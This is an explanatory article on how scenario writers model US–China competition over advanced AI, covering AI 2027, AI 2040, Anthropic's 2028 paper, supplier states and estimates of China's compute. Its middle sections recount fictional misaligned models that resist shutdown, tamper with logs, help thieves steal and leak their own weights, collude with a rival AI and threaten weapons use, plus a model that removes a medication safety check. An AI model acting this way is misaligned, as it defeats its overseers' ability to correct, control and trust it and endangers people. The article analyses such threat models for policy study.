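# Modelling US–China competition over advanced AI in existential-risk scenarios

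## What these scenarios are and why the United States and China are in them

A scenario about advanced AI is a step-by-step account of one possible future. Most start with today's companies and governments, follow them until machines outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and end with humans either in control of the outcome or not. Nearly all the best-known scenarios include a contest between the United States and China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the usual reason, which is that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories trying to build the most capable systems. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, which makes any conflict between them more dangerous. The ending often depends on how far ahead the writer puts the American side and how each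 government responds to the gap.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would handle most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

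Takeoff is the period in which AI does most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Better systems help build still better ones, and the loop may extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents AI companies now rely on may be an early stage of takeoff. Sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

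An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A permanent world dictatorship would count, but a terrible war from which people recovered would not. In these scenarios, the risk usually comes from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment is hard to rule out because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A misaligned superintelligence might harm people without being hostile to them, simply by consuming resources they need.

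Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI, and the frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts software and data centres as compute. Its glossary also defines misalignment and frontier AI, but not superintelligence, existential risk or takeoff, terms that come from a smaller and more speculative literature.

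### Four kinds of scenario

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a prediction. Its writers, among them the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expected the AI race to end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. In July 2026 the group released *AI 2040*, which describes a US–China agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction".

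In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues for a policy by comparing two scenarios for 2028, one in which Washington has tightened its rules on chips and one in which it has not. Tabletop games are exploratory and have no fixed ending. Players act as governments and companies and see where their moves lead. The AI Futures Project lists such exercises among the sources for its plan.

| Work | Date | Author | Purpose | Assumed leader |
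|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Predict | United States, by months |
| *2028* | May 2026 | Anthropic | Argue for tighter chip rules | United States, by 12–24 months or by only a few |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | AI Futures Project | Recommend a slowdown | Nobody for long: dozens of companies catch up |

The kind of scenario matters because an assumption that would undermine one can be harmless in another. The objection that Washington and Beijing will never sign a deal in 2029 would be serious against a forecast. But AI 2040 proposes the deal and says outright that it is not expected to happen. It does claim that certain consequences would follow from the deal, so it is fair to ask about those, for example whether one side would cheat and whether the other would notice.

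The main question about Anthropic's paper is whether a change in chip policy would produce the difference between its two scenarios for 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict, which does not make its argument wrong but is a reason to look for figures from other sources too. Neither scenario ends with people losing control of AI, so the paper is less useful on extinction than its place in this literature might suggest. A tabletop game can produce moves that no single author would have thought of, but a few sessions with a few players cannot show how likely those moves are.

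The AI Futures Project says it writes stories rather than lists of policies because most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed. It compares the exercise with the US military's war games over Taiwan. Every added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told, and readers tend to notice only the first effect.

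### Two routes from rivalry to catastrophe

Rivalry can push developers to skimp on safety until one of them builds a misaligned superintelligence and loses control of it. It can also lead to war, or let whoever builds superintelligence first dominate everyone else.

Safety tests take time, and a company with a rival close behind gives up part of its lead by waiting for the results. Its rival faces the same choice. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to make firms on both sides release models faster and with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. The reluctance to regulate is already visible. When Democratic lawmakers asked in September 2026 for quick legislation on AI safeguards, House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that rushing it would mean losing the race to China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on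 AI development*. The evidence on companies is more mixed, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development at about the same time. The AI Futures Project is pessimistic about the effect of such calls because it expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone.

For this route to end in catastrophe, misalignment has to be a real danger, and avoiding it has to take time. If aligning a superintelligence were quick and cheap, even a reckless competitor would do it out of self-interest. Nobody has settled whether these conditions hold. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar from the same year, which concluded that the evidence does not justify great confidence either way about whether power-seeking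 by misaligned AI is a large existential risk.

AI could lead to war in several ways. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might be tempted to hand its launch decisions to a machine. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments can each conclude that they would win. Rendall and colleagues give most weight to fear of a rival's future capabilities. If superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, nuclear deterrence would stop protecting the side without it, and that side might prefer to fight before that happened. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could beat the available countermeasures, but a government could still attack because it wrongly believed otherwise.

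Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war over it, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power for running data centres. Rendall and colleagues accept both reasons to expect restraint, but add that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two countries could in any case fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

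One actor could dominate the others without a war if it gained a decisive advantage, a superiority so large that it could impose its will on every rival. Writers disagree about whose domination to fear. Anthropic worries about the Chinese Communist Party, arguing that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that AI may remove the need for them. The AI Futures Project worries about any tiny group, including the head of an American company, that might control the only superintelligences in existence for some months.

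A scenario that reduces one of these dangers can increase the other. A long American lead leaves time for safety work but also gives China more reason to fear domination. Anthropic concludes that the United States should build a lead of one to two years and that safety talks with China go best from that position. Rendall and colleagues have much the same fear of a close race but conclude that Washington should avoid provoking one, since at most one side can win and it might not be the United States. The disagreement is over whether a country can pull far ahead without making its rival speed up or do something worse.

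### How the idea reached the scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), including the power that the first successful project might gain and the temptation for others to strike before it succeeds. Scholars of international relations took up the subject in the following years, but they wrote overwhelmingly about narrow AI, systems confined to one domain.

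Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, named the United States and China as the competitors in "Situational Awareness", a series of online essays published in June 2024, whereas Bostrom's first mover could have been anyone. In the chapter most relevant here, "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents, and that China was still a serious competitor. He thought a healthy American lead would keep an authoritarian state from dominating the world and allow time to make the technology safe. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

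That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Within weeks, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) rebutted the proposal. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. The paper argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because a rival that believes them has every reason to fight. AI 2027 then described the race with specific dates and quantities. Of the two works from 2026, Anthropic's paper is closer to Aschenbrenner, and AI 2040 is closer to his critics.

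### How things stand in late 2026

American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. Researchers in both countries estimate that Chinese models are roughly six months behind, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

Washington protects that lead mainly with export controls, the US and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A seller needs a US Commerce Department licence to ship chips above a set level of performance to certain countries, or to a company headquartered in one. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* traces the history. The first sweeping restrictions came in October 2022, and officials widened them a year later to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had engineered to fall just below the threshold. The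 Biden administration wrote a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. About a year ago President Trump also opened the way for licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip though not its best. His administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

All this governed where a chip went, and a Chinese company could still lawfully rent one in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rentals supply about 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22%, in figures that Mint carries. In mid-November the government moved against the rentals, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for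 AI in general.)

Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the licence requirement applies to foreign data centres that rent out more than 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance" to companies from 22 countries, including China. That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, which scores a little under 16,000. Operators have 90 days to get a licence, and commercial recommendation systems are exempt. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence as well. Enforcement has been thin, with only eight export-control officers covering the whole world last year, though Mint expects 20 by the end of this year.

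The two governments talk about racing and about caution, sometimes in the same week. Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control", yet his government rejects calls to slow down and sees them as a bid for American dominance, an analyst told CBS News. Their September summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned against regulation and Xi asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added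 that both leaders want a human involved in every major military operation, but no written statement from the talks includes that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That same week China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

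## Choosing which actors to model

Companies build AI models, governments try to steer those companies, and factories in other countries make the chips. Most scenario writers simplify this by treating each country as one decision-maker with one AI project. In their scenarios, the United States chooses how fast to go, China responds, and the gap between them is a single number of months.

A writer who models only two players can work out what each wants and how one side's move changes the other's best reply. Katzke and Futerman assume that only well-resourced states that control laboratories, data centres and chip plants could build the first superintelligence. They can therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back, but only if each can rely on the other to do the same. This analysis would be much harder with five companies, two governments and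 a Dutch supplier of chipmaking equipment. A two-player scenario is also easier to follow, because readers always know who is ahead.

Modelling the US and China as single actors leaves out rivalry among firms within a country, which can determine how fast AI is developed even when the foreign competitor is far behind. It also ignores the differences between a firm and its government. A firm has to satisfy investors and may spend less on security than officials would like. The model omits third countries too, although some supply parts that neither side can easily replace and others could join or wreck an agreement.

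Even governments are internally divided. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, neither superpower has defined what winning would mean, largely because people inside each still disagree about it. Some writers avoid fixing the set of actors in advance. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how few developers control the frontier.

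### How AI 2027 gets down to two projects

*AI 2027* reduces the American side largely to one actor by assuming that a fictional company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of all other developers. The other American firms seldom affect the plot. In July 2027 they release models that approach the capabilities OpenBrain had in January, realise that they are losing and press for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but it has already won over the President.

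China starts with several AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland regard DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others as strong contenders, and they invented "DeepCent" to avoid singling one out. In mid-2026 China's leader decides to nationalise AI research. The companies begin by sharing ideas, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. Pooling is China's one advantage in the story, because American firms own far more compute but divide it among themselves. The US government considers pooling too. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, to give the trailing companies' data centres to the leading firm, OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

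Modelling the competition as one American project against one Chinese project depends on two separate forecasts. The American one looks weaker now that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all competing at the frontier. It might still come true, because a company that keeps its best model for its own research could pull away from rivals using weaker ones. But researchers change employers and take ideas with them. The Chinese forecast depends on whether the government forces companies to merge. If it does not, the strongest Chinese company has only its own share of the country's compute.

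AI 2027 treats the firm and the government as separate actors, and its plot depends on this. The firm, OpenBrain, mostly stops its security team from adopting measures that would slow research. In February 2027 Chinese agents copy the weights of its model Agent-2, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough chips run it. A single actor representing the United States would have had less reason to accept the risk of theft. By October the White House fears that the company's aims may differ from the country's, and it puts officials on a joint committee. The scenario has two endings, which depend on what the committee decides about a suspect model.

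Allied governments have almost no influence. Britain has an agreement to examine OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company defines deployment as release to outsiders, so Britain learns nothing about the models OpenBrain keeps in-house.

### Adding two American rivals

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) includes more American companies than AI 2027. OpenBrain still leads, but two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind. The other deliberate change is that OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, fights back when people try to shut it down, whereas in one ending of AI 2027 it gives in. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive, so the differences in outcome cannot all be attributed to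 the extra firms.

Because their rivals are so close, all three companies hurry to sell their models. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication, and the model removes a safety check to make the program faster. Four intensive-care patients die. Protests follow, Congress requires companies to hand over frontier models for security testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. In AI 2027, by contrast, the leader keeps its strongest models in-house, and the public first hears of Agent-4 from a whistleblower.

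The firms also differ in how their models reason. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning in text so that staff can check it, and falls behind as a result. It switches to neuralese only after NeuroMorph's research shows how to avoid the bad behaviour it saw in earlier trials. The resulting model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned.

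When a leaked memo puts Agent-4 under suspicion, the President can order it and a second American model, Elara-3, to examine each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs and casts doubt on Elara-3. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway, a decision made much easier by having another usable American model.

A commentary on the scenario lists three main effects of a close race: companies race harder, release models earlier and produce a wider variety of systems. Racing raises the danger and early release probably lowers it, while variety could help or hurt because it makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely. The commentary gives racing little weight because in AI 2027 OpenBrain devoted only 3% of its compute to alignment, even without a close American competitor. That low starting point makes close competition look less harmful than it might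 otherwise. If the leading company would devote 20% when left alone, a rival one month behind could do much more harm.

China matters more in this version, although it starts far behind. It has spies in all three American companies and steals Agent-2 early on. In October it also steals Agent-4, with Agent-4's secret help, and by early November DeepCent leads the race. By then the American contest is nearly over. Elaris has absorbed NeuroMorph, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. The story starts with four competing companies but returns to one main project on each side. A writer who adds firms should also decide whether the government can merge them, and why it would.

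### When an AI system becomes an actor

An AI needs to be a separate actor in the scenario only if it doesn't do what its developer wants. Agent-4 is one because it has its own plans and enough access to carry them out.

AI 2027 treats hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as one actor. The collective tries to preserve itself, though individual copies do not resist shutdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this simplification by arguing that the copies are far more alike than the people in any organisation. Writers also simplify countries into single actors, with somewhat less justification.

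In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, these systems also bargain. DeepCent's staff give the stolen Agent-4 to their own model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is misaligned as well, and the two agree to cooperate because either one, acting alone, would probably end up powerless against the United States. Each would like to betray the other later, so they mix their copies throughout DeepCent's systems to prevent either from seizing power by itself.

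After Washington shuts Agent-4 down and DeepCent freezes its copies, Agent-4 leaks its own weights and offers its services to leaders of several dozen countries as protection against American dominance. Washington threatens sanctions against any government that accepts, and offers governments that admit inspectors a share in 15% of US AI compute. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

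Agent-4 and Deep-2, DeepCent's improved model, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They also expect their position to weaken as the United States uses its greater compute. So they threaten Elara-3 with conventional and biological weapons and offer to divide outer space. Deep-2 would get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 would get more than Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government.

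Elara-3 tells the White House about the secret bargain, and the White House accepts it. The governments publicly sign an arms-control treaty. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips and enforce both the treaty and the bargain. Consensus-1 needs specially made chips, which take months to produce, and the signatories have to switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute until those chips arrive.

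The author acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. A version in which the deal collapses into world war also seemed plausible, and the author chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo thought the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he often sees similar turns in the group's tabletop games. The bargain also requires the AIs to build a successor that will keep to their terms, and human developers in the story repeatedly fail at something similar.

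A writer can leave out the division of outer space and still treat a misaligned system as an actor. Such a system put China ahead just by letting thieves in. Defence officials in AI 2027 already fear that a rogue AI would ally with a foreign enemy. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to Cortés, who escaped Tenochtitlan and returned with the armies of the city's local rivals.

### Supplier states and middle powers

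In the AI 2027 scenario, Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory used with these chips, and the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Any of these countries could widen or narrow the gap between the US and China, but whether each counts as an actor in the model depends on who makes its decisions.

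The Dutch record suggests that Washington can often control ASML's exports to China. Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* describes how American officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019 and persuaded the prime minister not to renew the licence for EUV exports to China, before ASML had shipped any machines there. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports that The Hague sent a trade delegation to lobby against the MATCH Act, a more recent bill in Congress on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands did not apply pressure of its own in either dispute. On this evidence, a writer can treat ASML's exports as under American control, with some delay between a decision in Washington and its effect.

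The scenario *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, June 2026) takes the pattern further. In 2028 Washington makes the Dutch stop selling even older chipmaking machines to China, and the Netherlands gets nothing in return. A year later the United States rations frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier. The story ends with an ultimatum. According to *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026), Europe must let the United States control ASML or lose access to American computing power.

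Juijn and colleagues call their work disciplined imagination rather than prediction, and they want to frighten Europeans into action. Their assumption of a race may also produce part of the result. If only first place counts, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, looks like something to seize, but in a less winner-take-all contest it might be Europe's best source of leverage. A scenario writer could test this with a branch in which the Dutch threaten to withhold the machines from both the United States and China.

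Middle powers are advanced economies that do not build their own frontier systems, such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. None is likely to take the lead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries other than the United States and China will together own about 16% of the world's AI compute in 2031. Some could still become important hosts for AI data centres. The United Arab Emirates has announced a 5-gigawatt site, equal to about a sixth of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the start of this year.

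Amadori and colleagues include middle powers as actors in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* and conclude that each is nearly helpless alone. They assume that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. In their model, the superpowers then race until a laggard attacks, humans lose control or the winner dominates everyone else.

A middle power can attach itself to one side, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron wins without a ruinous war, keeps control of its AI and afterwards respects its ally's sovereignty, which nothing would compel it to do. If the model is right, most scenarios can leave out any single middle power. If AI progress stalls before machines automate research, other kinds of power matter again, and so do more countries.

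A coalition might achieve more. The same researchers have designed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would respond to dangerous AI research elsewhere with export controls, then sanctions, and finally economic isolation.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy. That objection is hard to answer if a coalition's only leverage is its population and GDP. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, argues that an agreement can succeed without universal membership if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. By that standard, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter more than several larger economies.

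Other proposals are more modest. *Europe 2031* recommends that the Netherlands, Germany and France join countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain for access to frontier AI, and perhaps to mediate between Washington and Beijing. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to invest in factories, robots and semiconductors rather than try to build frontier models, and to keep any ability they have to retaliate with nuclear weapons. These countries are more likely to affect the terms of a deal than who leads the race.

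### A test for adding an actor

A scenario should include an actor if its likely move would change who leads, how long the lead is or whether a deal holds. The move has to be likely because almost any government could do something dramatic. Russia does not meet this test in AI 2027. It tries to steal Agent-2 but fails, and the research secrets its spies obtain are of little use without a major project at home.

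Suppose that company A leads, company B, also American, is one month behind, and China's best project is six months behind. A suspects that its new model is misaligned and wants to pause for three months to investigate. If the analysis includes only two actors, the United States and China, the pause looks acceptable, since the United States would still be three months ahead. If it also includes B, A would lose first place after one month and end the pause two months behind, which gives it a strong reason not to stop. If A paused anyway, America's lead would shrink only from six months to five, but B would have carried on and may handle the same problem less carefully.

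The US government also belongs in this scenario as a separate actor from the companies, because it can order both to stop. If it did, A would stay ahead of B, and the national lead would fall to three months. A can pause alone for only one month before a competitor passes it, while the government can pause both companies for nearly six before the country loses its lead. Treating the government and the companies as one actor would hide this difference.

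The same test sorts the remaining candidates:

| Possible actor | Likely move | Include it? |
|---|---|---|
| China's leading project | Keeps working and tries to steal A's model | Yes, because theft could cut the lead to weeks |
| A weaker Chinese company | Keeps working | Only if Beijing would have to make it obey a deal |
| The Netherlands | Follows American export policy, perhaps slowly | Not in a story that lasts months, but in one that lasts years |
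| Taiwan | Keeps supplying chips | In a branch with a blockade or war |
| United Arab Emirates | Hosts very large data centres | In a branch with a deal, since developers might move there to escape it |
| A's suspect model | Hides evidence or helps thieves | Yes, once it handles A's security |

These answers can change during the scenario. If a theft brought China to within two weeks of A, China would take the lead two weeks into a pause imposed only on American companies, so a three-month pause would need Beijing's consent.

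## Estimating the gap in chips

That example used invented leads of one month and six months. AI 2027 bases its estimate mainly on chips, because compute limits how large a model a project can train and how many ideas it can test. In its story, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. The AI Futures Project's blog post *Why America Wins* defends this gap against readers who expected China to do better. It also explains that China, with a fifth of America's compute, would be only months behind because of the merger under DeepCent.

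### AI 2027's forecast, step by step

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which Romeo Dean published with the scenario in April 2025, starts with the world's supply of AI chips. Dean measures it in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the processing power of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. He estimated the stock in March 2025 at about 10 million. He expected performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35 times a year, and the chip area that factories produce to grow 1.65 times a year. Together, these rates give growth of a little over 2.2 times a year, which would bring the stock to about 100 million by December 2027.

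Dean expected two bottlenecks in production: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Silicon wafers were plentiful, since AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's relevant capacity in 2023.

World supply has so far slightly exceeded Dean's forecast. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google's 5 million were about a quarter of the world total, which implies 20 million. For 2026, Dean projected that the industry would produce 25 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million, and Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

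The next step is to divide the stock among countries. Dean estimated that China's four largest technology companies owned 9% of it at the end of 2024. He added half of the 9% that lay outside the United States and China, because much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore and probably served Chinese users. This brought China's share to about 14%, and he expected it to be about 13% in 2027. The blog post gives the United States 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%, with little change through 2027.

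The blog post uses spending figures to support the claim that the gap will stay about the same. In 2025, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and export controls raised the price of their compute by about 60%. These figures imply that America was adding compute more than six times as fast as China, which is a little worse for China than the existing ratio of five to one.

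The last step is to estimate how much of each country's compute goes into one project. By country, the United States leads China by 75% to 15% of world compute, or five to one. The blog post then assumes that China merges two thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, into a national project by 2027, while American compute stays split among companies, the leading one having 15–20% of the world's. The leading American project would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. Dean gets a similar share for the Chinese project, about 12% of world compute, if China has 13% and puts 90% of it into one project.

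| China's share of world compute | Part in one project | Project's share of world compute | Advantage of a US company with 15–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (blog post) | 67% | 10% | 1.5–2 times |
| 13% (Dean) | 90% | 12% | 1.3–1.7 times |
| 13% | 40% | 5% | 3–4 times |

Lowering the concentration from 90% to 40% changes the ratio more than twice as much as replacing 13% with 15%. The 90% is also less well supported than the chip counts, because it is Dean's guess at how much of its compute China will devote to developing advanced AI rather than to recommendation feeds and other uses. It gives the size of a single project only if the companies also merge. If four equal companies shared that 12%, each would have 3%.

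Dean also gives inconsistent figures for the starting point, writing in one place that China devoted 20% of its compute to advanced AI in late 2024 and in another that it devoted 40%. The lower figure fits his estimate that this work used 2–3% of the world's compute, while 40% of China's 14% share would be almost 6%. So the forecast probably requires China to go from 20% to 90% in three years. Dean expects a similar rise at Google, from about 30% to 90%, but Google would not have to absorb its competitors.

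The American side of the ratio also depends on politics. In Dean's forecast, the five largest American developers together use about 65% of the world's compute in late 2027. If the US government merged all five, the ratio by project would rise back above five.

### How much compute China has now

Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. The 11.5% in Europe 2031 is close to AI 2027's 13% by coincidence, so neither figure corroborates the other. Europe 2031 takes its figure from Epoch AI's ownership data and measures compute in gigawatts of electrical power, but Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), while OpenAI's chips use about 1.1.

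Europe 2031 acknowledges in a footnote that the same ownership data give China a share of only about 5% when measured by processing power. Measuring in gigawatts instead causes little distortion in a scenario that mainly compares Europe with the United States, since both use the same kinds of chip. It matters more in a US–China scenario because it more than doubles China's share.

The 5% figure is too low for a different reason. It covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made, but leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. China had about 1.2 million more from legal and domestic sources, so the total inside the country was roughly 1.9 million, or 9% of the world's stock. Customs records give a similar share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics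 of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Smuggling is the least certain part of this sum, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that total comes from two cases, the diversion of servers made by the American company Supermicro and the chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The researchers then guessed that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

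A second estimate, which multiplied the number of dealers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each sells, was somewhat higher. The two methods are a useful check on each other, though both rely on some of the same news reports. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Across the full range of smuggling estimates, China's share of world compute would be about 7% to 14%.

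Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. According to the Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on American chips that cannot legally be sold to them. The Institute for Progress estimates that rentals make up 24% of all the compute China uses. If that proportion already held at the end of 2025, rentals would raise the Chinese total to about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's stock. That is close to Dean's figure, which also counts chips by who uses them.

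| Estimate of China's share | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Chips Chinese companies own, by processing power, without smuggling | Epoch AI's ownership data |
| 11.5% | The same chips, by electrical power | Europe 2031, using Epoch AI's ownership data |
| About 10% | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | Epoch AI's customs data |
| About 12% | Owned, smuggled and rented chips, by processing power | The sum above |
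| 13–14% | Chips China uses, at home or abroad | Dean's forecast |
| 15% | Advanced chips in 2024 | AI Futures Project's blog post |

The AI Futures Project adds that its estimated shares are consistent with a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers. Such surveys are least reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because the country's infrastructure is opaque.

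Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI's share of the world's stock was about 9%, which matches Dean's projection for a leading company at that time. To reach the 18–20% he projected for the end of 2027, OpenAI's compute would have to keep growing much faster than the world's stock. That may happen for a while, because OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute this year as last.

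On these numbers, concentration looks even more important than in the original forecast. At the end of 2025, all the compute inside China came to slightly more than OpenAI had. If Beijing had merged 90% of it into one project, that project would have had about as much compute as OpenAI. With 40%, it would have had less than half as much. China had not merged its companies, and DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, according to the blog post.

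### Whether China can keep its share

To keep its share at 13%, China would need 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, so it would have to increase its compute more than fivefold in two years. Chinese factories can supply only a small part of that.

Anthropic writes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from the high case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire published in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. That case doubles the highest public estimates of Huawei's production. In his middle case, Huawei makes less than 3% as much as Nvidia, falling to 1% by 2027. Anthropic therefore quoted the estimate more favourable to China, although the lower one would have supported its argument better.

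Epoch AI's newer and more detailed model gives a figure between those two estimates for 2026. In it, Huawei makes 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or just under 4% of Nvidia's output. All these percentages compare two companies' output over one year, so they don't measure each country's share of the existing stock of chips. They also exclude Google's and Amazon's chips in the US and those of Cambricon and other designers in China.

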